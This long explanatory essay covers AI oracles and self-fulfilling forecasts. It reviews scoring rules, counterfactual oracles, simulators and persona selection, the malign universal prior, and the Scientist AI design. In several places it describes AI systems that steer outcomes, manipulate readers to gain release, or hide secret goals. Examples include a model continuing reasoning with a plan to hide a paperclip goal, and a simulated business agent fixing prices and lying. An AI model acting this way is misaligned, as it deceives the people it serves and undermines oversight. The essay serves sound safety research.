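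A designer might try to fix this with a better scoring rule. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules whose best-scoring forecasts are as close to self-consistent as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how sharply people's reactions change with the forecast. These rules reward accuracy very unevenly. A human forecaster might have to be paid millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecasts arbitrarily close to self-consistency.

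These rules still rank the self-consistent forecasts against each other. The paper's rule favours whichever of the two outcomes the designer lists first. If the designer lists "no run" first, the oracle scores better when the bank survives. This helps only if the designer already knows which outcome is good, and it gives the oracle a stake in what happens to the bank.

Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation when audits are possible. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the analysis covers only yes-or-no predictions and particular kinds of reaction to them.

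### When training rewards steering

Whether a real machine would learn to prefer 0.99 depends on how its engineers train it. Training on a fixed record of the past, as in Langosco's example, does not reward that preference, because the machine's forecasts cannot change the record.

The incentive can arise when the outcomes of published forecasts feed back into training, but whether it does depends on the training method. Ordinary gradient descent moves each forecast towards the outcome that occurred, without accounting for how a different forecast would have changed that outcome. If the machine starts by publishing 0.3, runs happen 5% of the time, so training lowers the forecast to 0.05. If it starts at 0.6, runs happen 99% of the time, so training raises the forecast to 0.99. The result depends on the starting forecast, regardless of which final forecast has the lower loss.

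Other methods do compare forecasts by the results of publishing them. Oesterheld and colleagues mention policy gradients, a common form of reinforcement learning, and methods that try random forecasts and learn how well each one scores. They also warn that engineers can introduce this comparison without noticing when they search for the best training settings.

| Training method | Forecast it reaches for the first bank |
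|---|---|
| Small gradient steps, starting from 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Small gradient steps, starting from 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Publish random forecasts and keep the one with the lowest average loss | 0.99 |
| Train one copy from 0.3 and another from 0.6, then keep the copy with the lower loss | 0.99 |

In the last row, training gave neither copy an incentive to cause a run. The engineers introduced that incentive when they chose between the copies.

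Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about this uncertainty. A company has a machine, trained by something like gradient descent, that predicts whatever its users ask about, and the characters argue about whether it will make self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician suggests that training might never settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that the forecasts could go in circles or wander forever. The bank that the government rescues is an example. Training would raise any forecast below 0.5 and lower any above it, so the forecast would never settle at a correct value.

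Users can also push a predictor towards self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose someone regularly asks a machine what they will do next and often follows the answer. The forecasts they are most likely to follow come true most often, so the machine learns to repeat them, and the person's behaviour becomes more regular. Together they move towards a self-consistent forecast, although neither is searching for one.

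A predictor trained on a fixed record may still steer events after deployment. If it has a good world model, it can work out that a forecast of 0.3 would be wrong once the ministry published it. If it then looks for a forecast that would be right after publication, it finds two, and its training has never rewarded one over the other. How it chooses between them determines what happens to the bank. Langosco worried that a predictor's many small decisions in favour of accuracy might generalise into a preference for accuracy by any means. A machine with that preference would pick 0.99, even though it had never been rewarded for causing a run.

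The machine might not need to recognise the published forecast as its own. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that belief in "superpredictors" could be enough. For example, the machine might have learned that the forecasts on the ministry's website are always correct and always at least 98% certain, without connecting the website to itself. To predict whether there will be a run, it first predicts the forecast on the website. Only 0.99 fits both conditions, so it answers 0.99. The ministry publishes this answer, and customers panic.

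### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the pessimistic assumption that the oracle is an extremely intelligent agent that maximises its reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would manipulate people into releasing it. They propose to ensure that the oracle gets no reward from giving that answer.

Their counterfactual oracle first gives its answer. With some small probability, an automatic mechanism then hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. A second automatic system waits to see what happens, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

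R = I · S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity it has to predict, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. Because an answer that people read always earns zero, the oracle can't gain from their reactions. Its best policy is to report what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the same result in causal terms, where the oracle has no incentive to influence the state of the actual world because that state doesn't affect its reward.

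This removes the incentive to cause a bank run. It also usually leaves only one correct answer, because the chance of a run without a forecast is a single number. If that number is 0.05, the oracle answers 0.05, customers stay calm, and the published forecast is correct.

But suppose there are already rumours about the bank, so that the chance of a run is 0.6 without any forecast. Customers would react to published forecasts as before. The oracle answers 0.6, the ministry publishes it, and the chance of a run rises to 0.99. The oracle has caused a panic it had no incentive to cause, and its forecast is wrong. If the ministry had published 0.05 instead, that forecast would have been accurate and would probably have saved the bank.

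Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error by training a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The self-consistent prediction was 10.5. During training, the network's error fell to zero on the erased predictions but not on the ones investors saw.

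The design has other costs:

- People sometimes have to go without an answer, and the oracle learns only from those cases. If erasures happen 1% of the time, it gets feedback on about one question in a hundred.
- Someone has to be able to check the answer after an erasure. If the vaccine machine's recipe stays hidden, an automated laboratory would still have to make the vaccine and test it. Otherwise the machine would have no reason to print a good recipe.
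- After an erasure, people mustn't put the same question to a second oracle. The first one might expect them to, and it would then predict what happens when they read the second one's answer.
- The automatic scorer must itself be impossible to manipulate.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids the first drawback with a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the machine uses for planning, so users see every answer.

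Heitzig's more basic objection is that the premise of a counterfactual answer is false once people have read it, and that they knew it would be when they asked. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer describes a situation they are not in. This objection is strong for the rumours about the bank, but it matters much less for a question such as which of two recipes works.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This limits how much it can influence its readers, but it doesn't remove the incentive to give self-fulfilling answers. If the only options are "run" and "no run", and bank customers panic when they read "run", that answer is right 99% of the time and "no run" only 95%. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking questions where an answer can make an unlikely event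 likely.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig wants to keep a prediction's influence on what it predicts, because people consult an oracle to act on its answers. He worries that the oracle chooses between self-consistent answers. In June 2026 he published a proposal that it report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule.

If the only requirement is that the oracle's published set C contains the chance of a run once C is published, the oracle still has to choose what to publish, because {0.05} and {0.99} both meet it. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always meets it too, but gives people no information.

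Heitzig's actual condition is stricter:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here f(C′) is the chance of the event if the oracle publishes the set C′, and the empty set stands for no forecast. Readers may narrow the answer C down to any subset and act as if that subset were the whole answer. The resulting chance must always be in C, and every number in C must result from some such reading.

To show that such a set exists, Heitzig considers the operation that turns C into the right-hand side of the equation. Enlarging C can only add numbers to the result, because a larger C has more parts. By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, any such operation has a smallest set that it leaves unchanged. The oracle reports this set, so it has no choice of answer. Heitzig also proves that the set is never empty, that it contains only the ordinary probability if readers' reactions make no difference, and that it covers everything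 from 0 to 1 only if every set that meets the condition does.

We can find the set for the bank by starting with an empty set and adding the chance of a run that results from publishing each version. Suppose customers react to the highest number they see. Without rumours, the chance of a run with no forecast is 0.05, so 0.05 goes into the set. Publishing {0.05} also leads to a chance of 0.05, so nothing new appears and the answer is {0.05}. With rumours, the chance with no forecast is 0.6. Publishing {0.6} raises it to 0.99, so the answer is {0.6, 0.99}.

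The smallest set can leave out some self-consistent forecasts, such as 0.99 when there are no rumours. Heitzig therefore offers a second version, the smallest set that meets the condition and contains every self-consistent forecast. The table compares the proposals, with the chance of a run after publication in brackets.

| Method | Answer without rumours | Answer with rumours |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on published forecasts | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.99 (0.99) |
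| Counterfactual oracle | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.6 (0.99) |
| Heitzig's smallest set | {0.05} (0.05) | {0.6, 0.99} (0.99) |
| Heitzig's wider set | {0.05, 0.99} (0.99) | {0.05, 0.6, 0.99} (0.99) |

The wider set treats all the self-consistent forecasts alike, but it causes a panic even without rumours, because customers see the 0.99. The designer must choose between the two versions in advance.

The sets can also be awkward to report. In Heitzig's example of a start-up's chance of success, the smallest set is an interval plus scattered separate points. He shows that the answer is simpler if the oracle may report only intervals and three conditions hold: a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, the reaction to forecasts has no jumps, and people never react more extremely to a range than to the single numbers in it. The interval then runs from the chance without a forecast to the self-consistent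 forecast reached by starting there and updating repeatedly. This result doesn't cover the bank, because its customers' reaction jumps at 0.5. Heitzig also proves that a computer can find an approximate answer to any chosen precision in a limited number of steps.

A fixed rule removes the oracle's choice but doesn't by itself remove the incentive, because the rule relies on the oracle's estimates of how people would react to sets that nobody publishes. Suppose there are no rumours, and the oracle wrongly estimates that publishing {0.05} would cause a panic. The rule then gives {0.05, 0.99}. The ministry publishes this set, customers panic, and the oracle's forecast of 0.99 for that case is correct. Its expected loss is 0.056, compared with 0.199 if it had estimated correctly, and the mistake can't be detected from the outcomes. Training that rewards low loss on published outcomes could therefore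 favour the false estimate.

Heitzig proposes training the network only to predict reactions accurately, with no training signal passing back through the set that the rule selects. But engineers could still bring the incentive back by training several networks and keeping the one with the lowest loss, as they did with the two copies. Heitzig also lists as an open question how to estimate reactions to answers that the oracle never gives. The Scientist AI design, discussed in a later section, treats published predictions as interventions, so its predictor doesn't have to look for a self-consistent answer.

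When there are rumours, every method in the table ends in a panic, although publishing a forecast of 0.05 would calm customers and come true. An oracle that picked 0.05 for that reason would be choosing its answer for its effect on the bank, which these designs are meant to prevent. Officials can still choose an announcement for its effect if they see the counterfactual answer privately and ask what each possible announcement would do.

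## Predicting agents and the agents inside a prediction

To forecast a bank run, a machine has to predict people who are trying to protect their savings. Rough statistics may be enough for this, such as the share of customers who panicked last time. To predict the next page of a virologist's notebook, the machine has to work out what the virologist will conclude, which rough statistics can't tell it. If it does this by imitating the virologist's consequentialist reasoning, the dangers may be much the same as an agent's, according to Arbital.

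The fourth place an agent might be is in what the machine models. Here the goals belong to the people in the prediction, and it isn't obvious when those goals become a problem for whoever reads the prediction.

### One predictor and two players

Suppose engineers train a network only to predict the next move in records of chess games. Each record labels the player as a master or a novice. In one position the winning move is a knight sacrifice, which masters find 70% of the time and novices 5%. A well-trained network gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.70 if the player is labelled a master and 0.05 if the player is labelled a novice.

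Anyone who wants strong moves can write "master" at the top of the game record and play whichever move the network predicts is most likely. These moves will steer the game towards checkmate, but the aim of winning comes from the label. An agent that wanted to win would choose the strong move whatever the label, whereas the predictor gives a weak move when the label describes a weak player.

If the label is missing, the network has to infer it. Suppose masters and novices are equally common, and the player has just made a blunder that novices make 20% of the time in such positions and masters 1%. The probability that the player is a master falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, and the probability of the sacrifice on the next move falls from 0.375 to about 0.08. The network is as able to find the sacrifice as before, but it predicts a worse move because the blunder is evidence about who is playing.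 A text predictor used as an oracle has the same defect, since the most likely answer to a question may be a common mistake.

A model that predicts planners well must reach the same conclusions as they do, but not necessarily by the same method. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network played well without an explicit search, whereas Leela's network learned to look ahead.

### Language models as simulators of characters

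Language models are trained on text that people wrote for their own purposes, but they have no direct access to those purposes. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that models can still learn about them. To predict the next word, a model can infer what the writer probably believes and wants. These inferences then shape the text it produces, much as a person's intentions shape speech. He said this was true only "in a specific, narrow sense" and described the models of the time as error-prone.

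A writer known as Janus took the idea further in an essay called *Simulators*, published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. As *Janus' Simulators* recounts, safety researchers had spent years comparing agents, genies and oracles, and Janus argued that models like GPT belong to a fourth category, simulators, which can produce the behaviour of many different characters. On this view, a character can have ambitions that the simulator lacks, just as people have ambitions that the laws of physics lack.

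Janus also proposed the "prediction orthogonality thesis" that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to its own. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) basically agreed, but doubted that a capable model could simulate one writer in isolation, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expected it to model the writer's immediate environment in some detail and more distant things roughly.

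*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chat model to a player in the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object before answering yes or no, but the model never settles on one. Each answer rules out some possibilities, and if the guesser gives up, the model must name an object that fits the answers so far. Its character is likewise a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation continues. The paper adds that the model need not explicitly represent any of these characters.

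### What training by reward changes

Pretraining produces a plain predictor, a model that has learned to predict existing text. Before releasing it, companies usually train it further on conversations between a user and an assistant. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores the model's own answers.

In pretraining there is a fact about which word came next, and the model can be right or wrong about it. When the model writes its own answer, there is no such fact, only a score. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. The best policy under that penalty is

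π(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where p(y) is the pretrained model's probability for answer y, r(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the vaccine machine's pretrained version answers a question with "nobody knows yet" 80% of the time and with a confident recipe 20% of the time. Graders give the first answer a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. The recipe's share rises to 65% if β is 0.5, and above 99.9% if β is 0.1.

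With a strong penalty, one can read the result as a prediction conditioned on graders having liked the answer. Hubinger and colleagues counted this kind of training among the ways to condition a predictor, though they were unsure how well the description fits. As the penalty weakens, the original prediction matters less and the score matters more. If the score depends on whether a program ran or a customer paid, training selects answers for those effects.

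### How training selects a persona

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, is the most detailed recent account of the result. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, people who use a chatbot are mostly dealing with this character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah think it makes sense to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as one does with a character in a novel, even if it makes little sense to speak of the beliefs and goals of the network that simulates it.

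Their proposal explains a strange experimental result. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's program is more likely to be malicious, so the training is evidence that the Assistant is that sort of character. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, writing it showed only obedience, and the model did not become broadly malicious.

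Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the networks. Lu and colleagues found a pattern of activity that tracks how closely a model's character resembles the Assistant. The same pattern exists in the model before the later training, and there it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Another group found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls the malicious behaviour and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

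For an oracle, it matters whether the Assistant persona accounts for all of the agency in the system. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. On an intermediate view, training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters according to which earns more reward.

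Their example of switching poses a problem for anyone who wants truthful answers. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers reward it for being knowledgeable but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice lying, or to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the model misleads its users although neither character lies, so a test that looks for signs of lying in the character's thoughts might find none.

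One test in the paper shows why a trained chat model is no longer a plain predictor. In the test, a user says that a coin flip will decide whether the next task is a harmless question about dice (heads) or writing a program to poison a city's water supply (tails). The researchers cut the user's message off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, with other tasks and with the sides swapped, it consistently favoured the task that the Assistant prefers. The pretrained version of the same model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

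A fair coin has no such bias, so later training had made the forecast worse by shifting it toward what the Assistant prefers, even in text that wasn't the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network itself may have acquired preferences, the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to predict stories that go the Assistant's way. They don't think their observations show which explanation is right. Outside conversations, trained models mostly continue text as pretrained ones do, which counts against an alien agent with steady aims of its own.

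More training by reward could change this. Networks that learn chess or Go from random settings by reward alone become superhuman with no human character to imitate, so their goal-directedness must come from somewhere else. Marks and colleagues expect that much more of this training would give agency outside the persona more chance to develop, but they hadn't noticed their persona selection model becoming less accurate during 2025, when such training grew substantially. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The persona selection model* pointed to a different prediction in the scenario *AI 2027*, where heavy reinforcement learning distorts the existing persona.

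### Asking for text that an AI would have written

The central concern of *Conditioning Predictive Models* is that even a plain predictor can give dangerous answers if the most likely author of the text is dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues picture a language model as predicting what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process by which text gets onto the internet and into the training data. A prompt specifies text that the camera has shown, and the model infers what sort of world would have produced it, including earlier events. For example, if tomorrow's news reports that someone has dug up treasure in Toronto, the treasure was probably there yesterday.

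Now suppose the prompt is the opening of a paper that describes an astonishingly good vaccine. The model believes that 0.1% of vaccine papers come from highly capable AI systems. It also believes that one in ten of those papers would be this good, compared with one in a million papers by humans. The odds that an AI wrote this one are then

(0.001 × 0.1) : (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 100 : 1

The model continues the paper as an AI would. If it predicts that a fifth of such AIs would sabotage a recipe, the reader has about a 20% chance of getting a sabotaged one. The predictor has no wish to harm anybody, and its prediction may be accurate.

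Asking for better work makes the model more likely to predict an AI author, because humans are unlikely to have written such work. Hubinger and colleagues' main remedy is to choose conditions that point to human authors. If the paper carries a date of 2015, and the model estimates that AIs wrote one in a billion papers that year, the probability of an AI author drops to about 0.01%. But the date is only part of the text given to the model, and someone could have forged it. The remedy also limits the answer to what an exceptional group of humans might have produced. One could get more from the model by asking for the result of a long research project, so that it has to predict what the researchers would find.

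The same care applies to step-by-step reasoning. If the model is predicting a reasoner, users can trust the steps only as far as they could trust that reasoner. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this holds even without superhuman ability, since nobody should trust a human doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence either.

Marks and colleagues report something close to this in a real system. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips and included a plan to hide it. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded such a goal. The model seems to have supplied the kind of secret that AIs have in its training texts. The researchers also cite Tice and colleagues (2026),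 who found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of good AI made it behave better.

Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. They assume that the model is a predictor, and the coin test is evidence that chat models no longer quite fit that description. In an online discussion of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, one of them said that the chain of inference from text to hidden causes is only a way of thinking about predictors, and that they don't expect to find it literally inside a network.

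### Hypotheses that contain agents

In these examples, the machine makes predictions about an agent. Paul Christiano described a stranger possibility, in which agents produce the predictions of Solomonoff induction, an idealised way to predict any sequence of data. The method considers every possible computer program, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and discards any program that fails to reproduce the data so far. No computer can carry it out, but it is a common model of how to weigh hypotheses perfectly.

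Christiano's argument runs as follows:

1. Some very short programs compute whole universes with simple laws, and given enough time, intelligent life probably appears in some of them.
2. A civilisation in such a universe might discover that a short program could generate its world. It could then infer that somebody elsewhere may be using Solomonoff induction, with that program among the hypotheses.
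3. If it wants to influence that outside world, it can work out what data the predictor is likely to receive and arrange for its own universe to output the same data.
4. Having been right for long enough to gain weight, it can change its output when an important decision depends on the forecast.

The shorter of the two hypotheses gets more weight. Suppose the honest hypothesis takes 300 bits to describe our physical laws and another 200 to pick out the camera whose images we want to predict. The rival takes 200 bits for a simpler universe, 100 for a rule that reads data out of it, and 190 to cover the chance that its inhabitants target this camera. With these invented figures, the rival is 10 bits shorter and gets 1,024 times the weight. The inhabitants may need an enormous amount of computation to predict our camera, but Solomonoff induction does not penalize running time. *The Solomonoff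 Prior is Malign* summarizes the argument as the claim that many of the programs contain agents who will want to influence the predictions and will be able to.

*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* argues that the inhabitants can't know which part of their universe anyone reads. Suppose the program has 80 instructions that govern its output, each of which writes a 0, writes a 1 or does nothing. That makes 3^80 possible rules, about 10^38, and the inhabitants have no evidence favoring one over another. However intelligent they are, they can only guess, so it would be irrational for them to put much effort into trying to influence the output.

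Christiano replied that they don't have to identify the rule. They can ignore the vast majority of rules, which produce garbage, and write their message in many places at once, for example in unusually energetic events or huge arrangements of matter. The honest hypothesis also needs a rule for reading data, and an ordinary camera on Earth is a very obscure place to read from. He granted that the camera has some advantages, because it comes earlier in history and exists in a less crowded world, but thought them small. He also argued that the attempt could add little to the length of the hypothesis, since a civilisation that tries it with a probability of only 1% adds about 7 bits.

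Another objection, from a passage debated under *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the argument depends on a gap between the computing power needed to use such a predictor and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. The inhabitants live inside one of the predictor's hypotheses, so they have less computing power than the predictor does. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because different algorithms for the same problem vary widely in efficiency.

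The argument is hard to dismiss for the ideal method, but it has little direct bearing on the vaccine machine. A real network can't simulate a universe for billions of years to make one forecast, and training doesn't weight all programs by length. But if a machine searches among hypotheses and judges them only by past accuracy, a hypothesis that contains an agent with its own aims can still score as well as one without such an agent. An inner optimiser that behaves well only during training would be a practical example.

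### A predictor that doesn't know it exists

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Steven Byrnes, 2019) proposes to keep prediction safe with a system that learns to predict data, such as everything on the internet, but whose world model gives no special status to the system itself. It might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico is running an AI project, but it would never conclude that it is that project. Without that connection, Byrnes argued, it could not plan to protect itself or manipulate anyone, because its world model would not include its own ability to affect anything.

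Such a system can't take a question as a request, so ordinary code would search the system's world model for the most probable scenario in which, say, somebody discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. The system would compute the scenario, write it to disk and stop, and people would read the scenario to find the cure.

Byrnes saw a complication that could arise once newspapers report the discovery. If the system is then asked about Alzheimer's disease, it might predict that the famous oracle in Mexico finds the treatment, and it would have to predict what that oracle would say. If it predicted that the oracle would be manipulative, its own answer would be manipulative too. Byrnes considered this extremely unlikely but suggested asking for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to AI oracles. Hubinger and colleagues later proposed the same remedy for the problem of AI authors.

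A commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably solve the problems of agency, but thought that nobody knows how to build one. An oracle that knows it affects the world can predict the world better, so training for accuracy would tend to produce self-awareness. Byrnes had offered Solomonoff induction as a clear example of self-unawareness, but later withdrew it because the program it selects might well have a concept of itself. Another commenter pointed out that evolution has no self-knowledge but still produces things that preserve themselves and gather resources.

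A self-unaware machine could not plan to use its influence, but it would still have that influence. The machine that believed in superpredictors, for example, caused a bank run without recognising the published forecast as its own.

### When computing an agent means having one

A computer that simulates a calculator really adds, although one that simulates a storm produces no rain. Planning is more like adding. If a predictor works out a chess master's next move by comparing lines of play, that comparison takes place inside the machine, whoever we attribute it to. A detailed enough simulation of an agent therefore contains an agent, in the structural sense, while it runs, but a forecast of customer panic based on how often customers panicked last time does not.

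Whether the simulated agent chooses the words matters more to the reader of an answer. Suppose a factory manager would lie about his stock of vaccine. If a good predictor is asked whether he will lie, it will answer yes, and the manager's goals will have done no harm. But if it is asked to write his report, it will produce the lie, and anyone who takes the report for the machine's own answer will be as badly misled as if the manager had written it.

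The distinction between the network and the character it predicts also matters less if a scaffold carries out what the character says. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated business for maximum profit, it agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations. In a real business, customers would have paid the same prices whether the network or a character was scheming.

Whether an agent is simulated or part of the predictor matters a great deal for what the predictor outputs next. People can remove a simulated agent by changing the condition, as the chess predictor changes its play when "novice" replaces "master". An agent in the network itself, or in the hypothesis that makes the predictions, would survive the change. To tell the two apart, one could ask which of two recipes works in texts attributed to many different authors and compare the errors. If the errors vary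 with the supposed author, they probably come from the characters. If they are biased in the same direction whoever the supposed author is, as in the coin example, something other than the character is influencing the answer.

This makes a text predictor awkward to use as an oracle. It can predict what a virologist would write about a recipe, but people want to know whether the recipe works. Fornasiere and colleagues try to separate the two questions by marking text in the training data as someone's claim.

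## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no stake in outcomes

Scientist AI is a proposed machine that would give the probability that a recipe works, rather than predict what a virologist would write about it. It is the most developed current attempt to design a machine that has an agent's understanding of the world but does not choose its outputs for their effects.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described a revised design in plain language and wrote that they were testing each component at increasing scales. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) added formal definitions, requirements and a safety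 theorem, but reported no experiments.

### One sentence from source to answer

Suppose a manufacturer writes "Recipe A protects against the virus" in a press release, and hundreds of websites copy the sentence. An ordinary language model trained on those websites becomes more likely to repeat the claim, whether or not it is true.

Scientist AI first rewrites the sentence as "The manufacturer stated in a press release on 3 March that recipe A protects against the virus." This step is called contextualization, and the new record is true even if the recipe is useless. Almost everything people write becomes a record of this kind, with its source and date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements enter the dataset as plain facts. Text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", is recorded as the fact that somebody said it.

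Whether recipe A really protects people is now a hidden variable, which is either true or false but which no record settles. The central component, the Predictor, estimates its probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context of the query, and D_n is the dataset of n records. P_0 gives the probabilities before the machine has seen any records. The Predictor's estimate, Q(y | x), only approximates the posterior, because nobody can compute it exactly.

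Suppose that recipe A works with probability 0.2 before any evidence, and that the manufacturer would praise it with probability 0.95 if it worked and 0.90 if it didn't. The press release then raises the target probability only to 0.21. The copies add nothing, since websites copy press releases whether or not the recipe works. An independent laboratory then reports a successful trial, which has probability 0.80 if the recipe works and 0.05 if it doesn't. This report raises the target probability to 0.81.

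The Predictor can estimate a probability directly, or it can use relevant intermediate statements generated by the Explainer. Suppose its direct estimate for recipe A is 0.70, and the Explainer generates the statement "The laboratory ran the trial properly." The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.9. It gives recipe A a probability of 0.85 if the statement is true and 0.45 if it is false. The weighted average, 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.81, replaces the direct estimate. The Explainer determines which statements the Predictor uses, but the Predictor computes every probability. People can read the intermediate statement and dispute it.

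The Explainer is also used in training. Whenever a record reports a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations. Otherwise the Predictor might learn only who tends to claim what. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to usually be the better explanations, because one fact can account for many records. For example, if recipe A works, that explains the trial result, a fall in infections and a rival company's attempts to copy the recipe.

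Finally, the scaffold decides whether to release the answer. It asks the Predictor how likely some harmful event H is if the answer goes out, and how likely H is if the answer stays hidden. The designers choose H and describe it in ordinary language. The scaffold then calculates

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold)

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). If the result reaches a threshold α, the scaffold prints "noprediction". This check is called the guardrail.

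Suppose H is a mass poisoning, and its probability is 0.012 if people learn that recipe A probably works and 0.010 if they don't. The difference in log-odds is 0.18, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the scaffold releases the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of a refusal. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the difference in log-odds would be 3.7, and the scaffold would withhold the estimate.

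Under the rule, silence counts as the safe option, but it might not be safe during an epidemic. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

In consequence-invariant training, no candidate system gains or loses from the real-world effects of its deployed outputs. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the Predictor's training score, to each update of its internal numbers, and to the choice between saved versions. It forbids several common methods:

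- reinforcement learning on what happens after an answer, such as whether a customer pays;
- training on the approval of human graders, because their approval is an effect of the answer;
- keeping whichever version made the most accurate forecasts after publication;
- training on how well the system is expected to perform in future, as in some methods that plan with a world model.

Engineers may still train the Predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. It can learn what would happen if the finance ministry published a forecast of 0.99, as long as the training never favours a Predictor for causing the bank run. If the ministry publishes the forecast, the result can enter a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as an ordinary record. When several forecasts would each come true if published, the scaffold picks one by written rules that people can audit.

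The rule is hard to keep over many years of development. A company might drop a Predictor because customers disliked its answers, then train a new one with different settings. The effects of the answers would then have influenced the choice of Predictor, even if each training run followed the rule.

Fixing the dataset doesn't by itself ensure that a Predictor won't steer, because several different answers can all be accurate. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. Any published probability of a step to the right becomes the true probability if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor could drive the marker towards position 5 by publishing 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right.

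The formal version of consequence-invariance addresses this by requiring the Predictor to treat two futures alike whenever the prior does. Left and right are mirror images here, so any pull towards 5 must come with an equal pull towards −5, and the Predictor can't hold the marker at 5. It could still hold the marker at 0, which is its own mirror image. The condition also doesn't constrain predictions about futures that the past already determines, and it protects less when the world has fewer symmetries. For example, an epidemic that ends has no obvious mirror image in one that continues.

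An imperfect Predictor will make lopsided errors by chance, so the researchers don't require every Predictor to satisfy this condition. They require only that the training process treat mirror images alike. The process might still produce a Predictor that steers towards 5, but it must be just as likely to produce one that steers towards −5. The researchers need a further result to argue that training will rarely produce a dangerous Predictor.

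### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The same training procedure could produce many different Predictors, because the network starts with random internal numbers and sees its data in a random order. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. This limit applies to the whole period of use, unlike α, which applies to each answer.

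They sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, which measures how far each one is from the posterior. The theorem uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the internal numbers are still random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band.

At every step of training,

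P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose, for illustration, that R_shell is 10⁻⁶ and C_bad is 100. In each band, at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous before training. Training makes that fraction at most a hundred times larger, so the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most 10⁻⁴. This bound holds however training runs are spread among the bands, because the overall probability is an average of the bands' probabilities, none of which exceeds 10⁻⁴.

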